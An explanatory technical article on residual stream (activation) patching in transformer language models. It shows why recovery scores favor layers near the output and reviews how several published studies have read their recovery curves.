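# Why layer-importance rankings from residual stream patching favor layers near the output

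## What is residual stream patching, and how does it rank layers?

Residual stream patching is an experiment on a language model's internal state. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies the state at one layer from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves toward the first run's answer. Repeating this at every layer gives each layer a score, and researchers often treat the scores as a ranking of how much each layer matters for the answer. If the researcher copies the state at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its prediction, layers near the output tend to score highest, and they can do so even if they compute nothing.

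Residual stream patching comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. It is a coarse form of activation patching, which replaces any of a network's internal values with values from another run. Some papers call activation patching causal tracing or interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with residual stream patching and then patching single components.

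### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and each token occupies one position. To predict the next token, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

The model holds one vector per position, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. That vector starts out as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text. A stack of layers then modifies it, 12 of them in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3. Each has two parts. An attention layer moves information between positions: it reads the vectors at the current position and at earlier ones, never later ones, and writes a result at the current position. An MLP layer then processes each position separately. (The word "layer"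 does double duty here. "Layer 7" in a patching paper usually means the whole block, attention layer and MLP layer together.)

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. With $h_l$ for the stream at one position after layer $l$, the update is

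$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_l$ the attention layer's output and $m_l$ the MLP layer's output. In the notation of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), the attention layer takes $h_{l-1}$ at this position and all earlier ones as its input, while the MLP layer takes $h_{l-1} + a_l$ at this position alone. Applying the update repeatedly gives

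$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k)$$

so the stream after layer $l$ contains the summed output of every layer up to that point. The stream itself does no processing, as Elhage and colleagues stress, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. An answer that layer 8 wrote can still sit in the stream after layer 11 even if layers 9 to 11 contributed nothing to it.

After the last layer, $L$, the model reads its prediction from the stream at the final position, $T$:

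$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_{L,T})$$

LN normalises the vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into logits. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses this readout. Nothing else enters the formula, so anything the model has computed at earlier positions affects the prediction only if an attention layer has carried it to the final position.

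### The procedure

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through one pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, so the right continuation is "John". GPT-2's tokenizer splits each prompt into 15 tokens, counting a marker that opens the text, and the two differ only at the eleventh. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the first ten positions hold identical vectors in both runs at every layer, and patching them changes nothing.

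The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and at a chosen layer $l$ and position $p$ overwrite the stream with the stored clean vector.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual on the altered state.
5. Read off the logit difference at the final position: the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

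The researcher repeats steps 3 to 5 for every layer and position of interest. The design goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which compared a clean run, a corrupted run and a "corrupted-with-restoration" run. The paper based this comparison on causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much an intermediate variable contributes to an effect. It corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Swapping a word instead, as in the John and Mary pair, keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence.

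A raw logit difference is hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs. The result is the recovery:

$$R_{l,p} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}(l,p) - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the corrupted output, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, runs GPT-2 small on the same two sentences with "shops" in place of "store". The logit difference is 3.337 on the clean prompt, so the model gives "Mary" about 28 times the probability of "John". On the corrupted prompt it is −3.202. The gap is 6.539, so a patch that moved the corrupted run to a logit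 difference of 2 would have a recovery of (2 + 3.202) / 6.539, or about 0.80.

Recovery can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots the clean value, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output further in the wrong direction. Curth and colleagues set negative values to zero. They also keep only prompts where the changed word changes the model's top prediction, since otherwise there is nothing to recover.

The logit difference has an advantage over the plain probability of "Mary". Much of the network's computation on this sentence establishes that a name should come next, which raises both names' logits alike and cancels in the subtraction. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that, because the corrupted run strongly favours "John", a patch that merely damages the model and leaves it favouring neither name raises the score too. With the figures above, equal logits would count as a recovery of 0.49. Checking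 the two logits separately guards against this.

### Sufficient or necessary

The copy can go in either direction. Copying a clean vector into the corrupted run, as described so far, tests whether that one vector is sufficient to restore the prediction "Mary" when everything before it came from the other prompt. Copying a corrupted vector into the clean run tests whether the clean vector it replaces is necessary for that prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric.

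They illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Copying corrupted values into the clean run breaks the answer at every part of the circuit: the two embeddings, the head and the neuron. Copying clean values into the corrupted run restores the answer only at the neuron. Restoring just the head's output or one of the embeddings fails because the neuron still lacks one of the two words. The neuron's clean output already reflects everything upstream of it, so nothing upstream needs restoring.

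Redundancy has the opposite effect. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, while breaking only one leaves the answer unchanged.

The direction of patching matters much less for the John and Mary pair. Nanda explains in *how to think about activation patching* that the two prompts have the same task with different names, so swapping the clean and corrupted labels turns one experiment into the other. The direction would matter again if a third person gave the bag in the corrupted prompt, because no name would repeat and the task would have no single right answer.

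Both directions of patching favor late layers over early ones. At the final position, the stream after the last layer is both sufficient and necessary for the answer, because the model computes the answer from that vector.

### From a curve to a ranking

A recovery curve plots recovery against layer at a fixed position. For sentences of the John and Mary type in GPT-2 small, recovery at the second mention of a name, where the prompts differ, starts out full and then drops, while recovery at the final position starts at zero and rises. According to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information from the second mention to the final position.

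The simplest way to turn such a curve into a ranking is to take its peak. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) does this for prompts that report good or bad news, using an emotionally neutral version of the same sentence as the corrupted prompt. For each prompt, it records the layer with the largest patch effect and the size of that effect. The peaks for good news fall at 53–66% of the model's depth and those for bad news at 14–27%, and Venkatesh concludes that the models process the two at different depths. Another way is to sort all layers by the size of their recovery. Both methods put the last layers first when the curve rises toward the output, as it does at the final position.

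A researcher can also look for the layer where recovery increases most. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) locates a model's readout for a number-comparison task at layer 20, because mean recovery at the last token increases most there, from 0.09 to 0.55. If recovery keeps rising after layer 20, ranking layers by their recovery values would instead place every later layer above it.

### Before or after the layer, one position or all

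Zhang and Nanda found little agreement on how to do activation patching, and they studied the choice of corruption and metric. Two more basic choices also affect a layer ranking, but papers often don't state them explicitly.

Patching experiments differ in whether "layer $l$" means the stream before that layer or after it. Nanda patches the stream at the start of the layer, so the patch includes nothing that layer $l$ wrote. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches the output of the block, which includes everything the layer wrote. The vector after one layer is also the vector before the next, so the two conventions produce the same curve with its labels shifted by one. The shift is easy to misread. In a TransformerLens example, the plot seems to put the heads in layers 8 and 9, but the accompanying text explains that they are in layers 7 and 8. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*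 lists the library's separate names for the stream entering a block, the stream between its attention and MLP layers, and the stream leaving it.

The convention also determines where the curve ends. In GPT-2 small, a sweep over the 12 block inputs starts at the embedding and ends at the input to the last block. A sweep over the 12 block outputs includes the vector from which the model computes its answer. Patching that vector at the final token position gives a recovery of 1, regardless of what the last layer did.

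An indexing error in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) shows that inserting a nearly final state can produce high recovery at any layer. The experiment was meant to insert each layer's clean input at that same layer. In one model, StableLM-2, the stored states did not line up with the layers, so the code inserted nearly final states at every layer. Recovery was about 1 or higher at all depths and averaged 1.38 on the control questions. These scores might be misread as evidence that every layer was decisive. The paper excludes StableLM-2 from its conclusions.

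The other choice is whether to patch one position or all of them. Patching every position at once gives all later layers the same inputs they had in the clean run, so recovery is 1 at every layer and the layers can't be ranked. With a single position, the ranking depends on which one is patched. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives a clear example, where the corrupted prompt swaps names and the states at later marker tokens come to encode those names. At layer 12, patching in clean states at the name tokens restores 0.93 of the gap, while patching the markers restores less than 0.05. By layer 24, patching the names restores nothing, and recovery from patching the markers passed 0.9 well before then. Patching names, markers and descriptions together restores at least 0.86 at every layer, close to the recovery of 1 that patching all positions would give.

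Venkatesh's procedure for finding peak layers replaces "the corrupted residual stream at layer l" without naming a position, so a reader cannot tell from it which of these curves the peaks belong to.

Even when a paper settles both choices, a high score for a layer near the output leaves open whether that layer computes the answer or only contains it because an earlier layer wrote it. Venkatesh states the common reading that a layer is causally important for the computation if its clean state restores the clean output. Nanda reads the John and Mary results more narrowly, as tracking how information about the second name moves through the network rather than what the model computes from it. GPT-2 small might detect the repeated name at the position where it occurs and send the result to the final position, or it might send the name itself and do the comparison there. The patching results fit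 both accounts.

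## Why does a patch near the output recover almost everything?

A patch at the final position near the output recovers almost everything because few layers run after it. The clean vector already contains whatever the clean run had computed by that layer, and the remaining layers can move the output back toward the corrupted answer only by reading other positions. A patch after the last layer leaves no layers to do this, so recovery is exactly 1 in any model on any pair of prompts.

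### The final position after the last layer

Suppose a researcher copies the clean vector into the corrupted run at the final position $T$, after layer $l$. By the update equation, the model then reads its prediction from

$$h^{\text{patched}}_{L,T} = h^{\text{clean}}_{l,T} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (\tilde{a}_k + \tilde{m}_k)$$

where $\tilde{a}_k$ and $\tilde{m}_k$ are the outputs that the later attention and MLP layers write at that position in the patched run. If $l = L$, the sum is empty and the patched vector equals the clean one. The logits depend on that vector alone, so they equal the clean logits. The patched logit difference then equals the clean logit difference, and recovery is 1.

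This proof doesn't depend on what layer $L$ did, so recovery is 1 whether the layer wrote the whole answer or only zeros. The choice of metric doesn't matter either, as long as it depends only on the logits.

For earlier layers, the equation limits where a shortfall can come from. The other positions still hold corrupted vectors, and only attention layers read them. So recovery after layer $l$ can fall short of 1 only if some later attention layer reads a difference between the two prompts from an earlier position. Once no remaining attention layer does this, recovery is exactly 1 at every remaining layer. The score is the same whether the MLP layers in that stretch turn the collected information into an answer or do nothing. Curth and colleagues interpret full recovery before the last layer to mean that the final position has already taken in everything about the changed token and that no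 later layer brings in conflicting information.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) measured recovery from patches after each of the last two blocks of Mamba-130M. This 24-block model passes information between positions through a running state instead of attention, but it also adds each block's output to a residual stream. Jiang fine-tuned it on two tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Patching the readout position after the last block gave a recovery of 1.000 on both tasks in all four training runs. Jiang calls this result trivial and uses it only to check the code. Patching one block earlier gave a recovery of 0.975 for the bits and 0.984 for the brackets, although the last block still received corrupted states from every other position.

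Those two numbers show that the last block adds little that conflicts with the clean answer, but not which block computed that answer. The late blocks may well have computed it in this model, since the simple classifiers Jiang trained on each block's state could not reliably read the bit-counting answer until one of the last two blocks. But recovery after the last block would have been 1.000 whichever block computed the answer.

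Recovery at the last layer must be 1, so any other result there means that the code has patched the wrong thing. Jiang describes two ways this can happen. In GPT-NeoX models such as Pythia, a standard option for returning hidden states gives the last one with the final normalisation already applied, so patching it in before that step would normalise it twice. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the accumulated stream, so storing only the stream gives a state that is one block too early.

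### All positions at any layer

Suppose the researcher replaces the residual stream after layer $l$ with the clean vectors at every position. Layer $l+1$ computes its output from those vectors and fixed weights, so its output is the same as in the clean run. The stream after layer $l+1$ then matches the clean run too, and the same holds for every later layer up to the readout. Recovery is therefore 1 for every choice of $l$, so it can't be used to rank the layers.

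Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove the same result by induction, as part of an argument about how much memory a model needs while generating text. To test it, they ran SmolLM2-135M on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the second prompt's residual stream with the first's at one layer at a time. Whichever of the 30 layers they patched, the model answered "Canberra", with output probabilities identical to those of the unpatched Australia run. The same held at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

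The residual stream at the start of the network contains a question about Australia and presumably no trace of "Canberra". Copying it in still recovers the answer in full, because the later layers compute the answer from it. Full recovery therefore shows only that the remaining layers can produce the answer from the patched state, not that the state already contains the answer.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patches the full residual stream of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, and finds recovery of about 100% at every layer on a multiplication task. The paper describes this kind of patch as measuring the total information carried at each depth. The flat curve is easy to overinterpret because it follows from the architecture. The experiment would have given about the same figure at every layer for any task the model could do.

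The guarantee covers only the next token. If the model generated a second token, the layers up to $l$ would process the new position while attending to earlier positions that the patch did not change at those layers.

### The changed token before the first layer

Before the first layer, the stream holds only embeddings. If the two prompts differ in a single token, their embeddings differ at a single position. Copying the clean embedding into that position makes the whole stream identical to the clean run's. This has the same effect as patching every position, so recovery is 1.

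The argument holds only if the two prompts line up token by token. If the swapped word is two tokens long, the researcher has to patch both, and if it is two tokens in one prompt and three in the other, the activations can't be copied one to one. *Deneb-Vritra* handles this by patching names only when they have the same number of tokens in both runs.

Similar reasoning gives the values at the other ends. A patch before the first layer does nothing at a position where both prompts have the same token. A patch after the last layer does nothing anywhere except at the final position, because no attention layer remains to carry the information there. For two prompts that differ in one token somewhere before the end, the architecture therefore fixes all of these values:

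| Position patched | Recovery before the first layer | Recovery after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed token | 1 | 0 |
| Final position | 0 | 1 |
| Any other single position | 0 | 0 |
| All positions | 1 | 1 |

Nanda makes this point about the John and Mary prompts. Before the first layer, the answer obviously depends on the giver's position, the only one where the prompts differ, and after the last layer it depends on the final position. Nanda finds it more interesting that, in between, the information moves from one position to the other fairly abruptly and without stopping at any intermediate token. Curth and colleagues likewise note, before presenting any measurements, that patching the changed token's embedding or the last state at the final position would restore the prediction perfectly.

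### A four-layer example

A small made-up model shows how these fixed endpoints affect a ranking. It has four layers, and the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one early token. Each layer reads that token and writes directly to the final position, where the answer is scored. For simplicity, the layers' contributions add up, no layer alters the changed token's own vector in a way that matters, and there is no normalisation. The four layers add 0, 6, 2 and 0 to the clean answer's score in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run, so the clean score is 8 and the corrupted score is 0.

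If a researcher patches the final position after layer 2, the copied vector contains the 0 and the 6 that layers 1 and 2 wrote in the clean run. Layers 3 and 4 still read the corrupted token, so they add nothing. The score is 6 out of 8, a recovery of 75%. If the researcher instead patches the changed token after layer 2, layers 1 and 2 have already read the corrupted token and added nothing, while layers 3 and 4 read the clean one and add 2 and 0. The score is then 2 out of 8, a recovery of 25%.

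| Patch made after | Added by this layer in the clean run | Recovery at the final position | Recovery at the changed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 75% | 25% |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Ranked by recovery at the final position, layer 4 ties for first place even though it adds nothing. Layer 2 supplies three quarters of the answer and comes third. If the model had ten more layers after layer 4, all of them idle, they would all join the tie for first. The reason is that recovery at the final position is a running total. If $c_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, then

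$$R_{l,T} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_l}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_L}$$

and a running total of contributions that are never negative is always largest at the end. (Its increments, 0, 75, 25 and 0 points, do match what the layers add in this model.)

The bias reverses at the changed token. The score there is the total that later layers have yet to contribute, so it is largest at the earliest layers, and layer 1 ranks first even though it adds nothing. Researchers studying the same model and prompts would therefore conclude that early layers matter most if they patched this position and that late layers matter most if they patched the final one. At an intermediate token that passes information along, recovery is 0 at the first and last layers and can rise only in between, so the ranking would favor middle layers.

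The shift from names to markers in *Deneb-Vritra* is a real example of this. The markers read the names in layers 13 to 16. Restoring clean names after those layers is too late, because the markers have already read the corrupted ones. If clean markers are restored before those layers, they read the corrupted names again. A layer's score therefore depends heavily on whether the patch comes before or after the information moves, and on whether the information moves from the patched position or to it.

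### When the two curves do not add up

The two recovery columns in the example add up to 100% at every layer because the two patches together supply each layer's contribution exactly once. The patch at the final position supplies the contributions of all layers up to the patched one, and the patch at the changed token supplies those of all later layers.

Real models may not behave this way. Information may spend several layers at a third position before it reaches the final one, and neither patch works in those layers. Curth and colleagues find layers where recovery is low at both positions, and interpret these as the layers that mix information across tokens. Layers can also interact. If a late layer depends on both the clean version of the changed token and something an earlier layer wrote at the final position, neither patch is enough alone and the two recoveries sum to less than 100%.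 If either input is enough, both patches work and the sum is above 100%. The final normalisation is also a mild interaction, because it rescales each layer's contribution according to the size of the whole vector.

None of this affects the endpoints, because the proofs assume only that each layer's output depends on the vectors it reads. They do not require contributions to add up in the score.

### The curve need not rise steadily

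Suppose the four layers add 0, 6, 4 and −2 instead. The clean score is again 8, but patching the final position after layers 1 to 4 now recovers 0%, 75%, 125% and 100%. Recovery exceeds 100% after layer 3 because the copied vector brings in a score of 10, and layer 4, which reads the corrupted token, does not subtract the 2 that it subtracted in the clean run.

A recovery above 1 can be an ordinary result of a correct patch, so it doesn't prove that something went wrong. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* uses the rule that normalised recovery "cannot legitimately exceed 1" as one reason for discarding its StableLM-2 results. The rule is false in general, but the paper was right to discard those results because an indexing error had produced them.

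Choosing the peak of this curve would put layer 3 first, so the last layer doesn't always rank highest. But late layers still rank higher than they should. Layer 4 pushes the score away from the clean answer, yet it ranks second, ahead of layer 2, which contributes the most. At the changed token, recovery is 100%, 25%, −25% and 0%, and the two curves still sum to 100% at each layer. Setting negative recoveries to zero, as Curth and colleagues do, would raise the sum after layer 3 to 125%, which could be mistaken for an interaction between layers.

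The architecture guarantees only that the recovery curve ends at 1. Late layers tend to rank high partly because most contributions point toward the clean answer. A layer with a large negative contribution could bring recovery at the final position down to zero halfway through the network, and the curve would still have to return to 1 by the end.

### Reversing the direction

The bias remains when we copy corrupted vectors into the clean run. The natural score is then the share of the gap that the patch removes, and a score of 1 means that the output matches that of the corrupted run. Patching the final position after the last layer gives exactly the corrupted logits, so the score is 1. Patching all positions makes the rest of the run identical to the corrupted run, as does patching the embedding of the changed token before the first layer. The proofs require two runs of the same model and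 a complete copy, but either run can supply the copy.

In the additive example, copying the corrupted final-position vector into the clean run leaves even the middle of the curve the same. Doing this after layer 2 removes 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. With interactions, the middle can change, as Curth and colleagues found when they swapped "brother" and "uncle" in family stories.

Patching in each direction can miss components that the other finds, as in the Nobel Peace circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda also give a simpler example with three components, in which A and B feed into C and only C connects to the output. Both directions identify C, whether it needs both A and B or just one of them. Patching in both directions therefore helps find an A or B that one direction would miss, but it doesn't test whether C ranks high merely because of its position.

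A more direct precaution is to leave out the last layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) patched three models to find states that affect whether a model answers a question itself or accepts a score loss to consult an expert. When choosing a layer to patch at the final position, the study considered only layers up to 90% of the model's depth, which excludes the last five layers of a 42-layer model. This kind of cutoff removes the endpoint, where full recovery is guaranteed, but it can't remove a plateau that begins earlier, such as the one that starts at layer 3 of 4 in the example above.

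### Gemma-4-E4B, where late patches elsewhere cannot matter

One of the three models in that study, Gemma-4-E4B-it, has an architecture that changes some of these results. A standard attention layer computes a query vector for the current position and compares it with a key vector at each earlier position. The comparison determines how much of each earlier position's value vector to bring over. Each layer normally computes its own keys and values from the residual stream, and a patch at an earlier position can affect the final position only through them.

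In Gemma-4-E4B, only the first 24 of the 42 layers compute keys and values from the current residual stream. The last 18 reuse keys and values from earlier layers, according to Raschka, who writes explainers on language model architectures. They still compute their own queries, so each can attend differently, but they don't use the current state of the stream at other positions. The reuse is meant to save memory on long texts.

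From the 24th layer's output onward, then, the computation that leads to the prediction reads the stream only at the final position. You et al. point this out and hatch the states at earlier positions in their plots. Patching one of those states has exactly zero effect, even at the 24th layer's output, with 18 layers still to run. The recovery curve at the changed token must therefore reach 0 by 57% of the model's depth, whatever the task.

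In Gemma-4-E4B, layer 40 may still use information about the changed token even though recovery at that token has fallen to 0. The layer can read this information through keys and values that an earlier layer computed, which a patch to the residual stream can't change. In a standard model, a recovery of 0 would suggest that later layers no longer use what is stored at that token.

Patching all positions also need not give a recovery of 1 here. If a researcher copies in the entire clean stream after layer 30, the remaining layers still use keys and values from the corrupted run. Patches at the other positions therefore don't affect the output, and recovery is the same as from patching the final position alone.

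Gemma-4-E4B also departs from the standard update equation. Raschka explains that the model prepares an extra set of vectors from the input tokens, outside the main stack, and each layer uses its own slice of them to make an additional update to the stream. Patching the stream at the changed token leaves that token's extra vectors corrupted in all 42 layers, so even a patch before the first layer may not fully recover the clean answer. Patching the final position after the last layer still gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the model computes its prediction only from that vector.

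## What do published recovery curves show, and how have they been read?

Published recovery curves at the final position generally rise toward the output, as the architecture requires. Many of the papers claim only that a state carries some information, or that the information has reached a token by a given layer, and the curves support this. They do not support using the height of a curve or the location of its peak to say where a model computes something, as some readers do. A few published curves also conflict with values that the architecture fixes, which suggests an error in the experiment or its description.

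### GPT-2 XL and the "unsurprising" late site

The oldest of these curves come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The study used 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's embeddings cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The paper calls this drop the total effect and reports it as 18.6 percentage points.

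The researchers then restored one clean state at a time. At the last token of the subject, the average effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the total. (The appendix describes this peak as a rise to 15.0%, which would be only 6.5 points.) At the final position, restoring the state after the last layer recovers all 18.6 points. A ranking of all the states would therefore put this final state first, with more than twice the effect of the layer 15 state at the subject. The paper calls the strong effects at this late site "unsurprising" and treats the early site, at the subject, as the discovery.

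The architecture also constrains the effect at the early site, the last subject token. The effect there must fall to zero after the last layer, so late layers can't rank highest. It also tends to start low, because most subjects have several tokens, and restoring the embedding of the last one leaves the others noisy. If the token matters at all, the effect should therefore peak somewhere in between. But the peak's location at layer 15 and its size, nearly half the total effect, are findings about GPT-2 XL, not consequences of the architecture. They suggest that by layer 15 the last subject token holds much of the information the model needs to produce the answer, and that later layers still read it from there. Some subjects differ from this average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows".

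The study also restored the outputs of MLP or attention layers, instead of the whole stream, to find out which parts of the network contribute at each site. Restoring single layers had negligible effects, so it restored ten neighboring layers at once. Restoring MLP layers at the last subject token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the final position, where restoring ten attention layers centered on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

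This last figure is more informative about the late site than the 18.6 points, because nothing guarantees it. It suggests that attention layers well before the final layer bring much of the answer to the final position. The paper proposes that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. Its evidence for the claim about MLP layers goes beyond the recovery curve and includes an experiment that froze the MLP layers.

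### Curves as a record of timing

Curth and colleagues use recovery curves to find out when information moves. Their prompts are short family stories that end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which should be followed by "daughter". They changed one family relation in a story and patched either the changed word or the final token, with up to 30 stories per setting. In stories that chain more relations, recovery at the changed word generally fell at earlier layers, and recovery at the final token began to rise earlier on average. They conclude that models start to combine information across tokens sooner when the chain is longer.

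The fixed endpoints can't explain this result because short and long stories share them. Comparing two curves at the same position in one model is therefore safer than comparing two layers on one curve. The finding about the final token is the weaker of the two because it did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment on stories with more kinds of relations.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the task and found that the direction of the swap mattered a great deal. Copying in the state for "brother" when the story contained "uncle" restored the original answer much less often than the reverse. The fine-tuned models paid more attention to words like "uncle" than to those like "brother", so information about "uncle" had already spread to other tokens by the time of the patch. The same layer and token can therefore score high or low depending on which word the patch has to override.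 In the more varied stories, the two directions gave similar results.

*Deneb-Vritra* is similarly careful, framing its patching results as a question of what is sufficient and when. Recovery at the marker tokens passes 0.5 at layer 16 on both the main and held-out prompts. Patching the description, state and question tokens never moves the output by more than 0.05. Separate knockout experiments support the same timing for when information about the names reaches the markers, so this finding doesn't rest on the recovery curve alone.

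Neither these two studies nor Jiang's Mamba study concludes from a high score at a late layer that the layer computed the answer. Jiang's study used the guaranteed recovery of 1.000 only to check the code.

### A late rise that the endpoint does not explain

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why a model often uses a word it has been told to avoid. Rana used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and asked it questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris", with and without an instruction not to use that word. Rana then copied states from the run without the instruction into the run with it, at the position where the model chooses its first answer token, and recorded the change in the forbidden word's probability. The experiment used 125 prompts on which the model obeyed and 125 on which it did not.

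| Patch made after | Change when the model obeyed | Change when it disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–17 | under 0.01 either way | under 0.01 either way |
| Layers 18–19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Layers 20–23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| Layers 24–25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| Layers 26–27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The largest value, +0.38 at layer 27, is the average amount by which the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability, because a patch after layer 27, the last layer, reproduces the output of the run without the instruction. The value would be the same if the model had finished suppressing the word at layer 10, so it isn't evidence about what layer 27 does.

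The values just before it are more informative. A patch after layer 25 recovers at most 0.07 of the 0.38, or 18%, whereas the curve would have reached +0.38 early and stayed there if the model had finished by layer 10. After that patch, the state at this position comes entirely from a run without the instruction, yet the last two layers bring the probability most of the way back down. They can do this only by using information from other positions, where the effects of the instruction remain. So in these prompts the last two layers appear to act on the instruction.

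In the disobedient cases, the effect reaches its full size by layer 24. The other group's curve rises mostly in the last two layers, although both groups come from the same model and position and both curves end at a guaranteed value.

These are averages over very different prompts. Across the full dataset, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.90 in obedient cases where the word was very likely to begin with, but by 0.02 where it was unlikely. In disobedient cases, it lowered the probability by 0.19 for likely words and raised it by 0.41 for unlikely ones. An average change of −0.14 can therefore combine effects in opposite directions.

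Rana also replaced the attention output of one layer at a time, and none of these patches changed the probability by more than 0.10. A large late effect could still depend on attention if the suppression is redundant. The stream entering layer 26 may already suppress the word, while attention in the last two layers suppresses it again, so replacing either one alone would leave the other in place.

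Rana mostly writes that the late residual stream "carries" the instruction's effect, which is accurate. The paper also notes that the instruction could still play an early role despite the zeros in early layers, since later layers can read it from other positions. But it introduces patching as a way to test whether late-layer computations cause the failures. The height of the curve can't show whether they do, though the steep rise at the end is some evidence about the obedient cases.

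The numbers above come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, the patching code reused a stored state that earlier patches had modified. Rana now runs each patch from scratch and checks that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability exactly.

### Patching one model's states into another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) copies states between two models reading the same prompt, instead of between two prompts. The base model gives a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it, and the researchers patch in a state from a model with extra training to resist such suggestions. On prompts where only the trained model is right, a single patch at layer 26 corrects 78% of the base model's answers. Recovery is highest at layers 22 to 32 and low at early layers.

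When a patch goes from a further-trained model into its base model, copying the whole stream at an early layer may not restore the answer, because the base model's later layers then process it without the extra training. A patch transfers only the changes that training made up to that layer, so later patches transfer more of them and have an advantage here too. If training didn't change the readout, a patch at the final position after the last layer would correct every answer. The paper presents the result as a test of whether one state is sufficient to reproduce the effect of training, and 78% is good evidence that it often is. The result doesn't show that training changed layers 22 to 32 more than earlier ones.

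### Reducing a curve to one layer

Venkatesh makes the strongest claim about location among these papers, concluding that models process bad news in earlier layers than good news. The study patched three chat models with 16, 28 and 36 layers, using 100 pairs of prompts for each kind of news. A typical bad-news prompt reports a rejection from a PhD program, and its neutral counterpart mentions an email about the program. The score is the average log-probability of words like "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of words like "sorry" and "noted".

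The peak is the layer with the maximum patch effect, which Venkatesh defines as the change in score. This peak is hard to interpret for bad news. In the three models, good news raises the score above the neutral prompt's by an average of 2.66 to 6.27, depending on the model, while bad news lowers it by 3.39 to 9.45, so a successful bad-news patch has a negative effect. It is unclear from the stated procedure whether the maximum ignores the sign. If the sign counts, the peak is the layer where the bad-news patch lowers the score least.

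Suppose that a model handles good and bad news at the same depth, and that patching the final position after four successive layers changes the score by 0, 2, 4 and 3 for good news and by 0, −2, −4 and −3 for bad news. The signed maximum is at layer 3 for good news, but at layer 1 for bad news, where the patch does nothing. This would produce the pattern that the paper reports, with late peaks for good news and early peaks for bad news.

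This doesn't prove that the study made the mistake. Prompts with a larger maximum effect tended to have a more negative bad-news gap, with rank correlations from −0.49 to −0.68, and this result fits the use of absolute values better. But until the sign and the patched position are clear, the peaks are weak evidence that models process good and bad news at different depths.

Taking the maximum for each prompt also inflates the effect size, because it selects whatever happens to be highest. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer at the last subject token restored about 11 points when chosen separately for each fact, compared with 8.7 for the best single layer across all facts.

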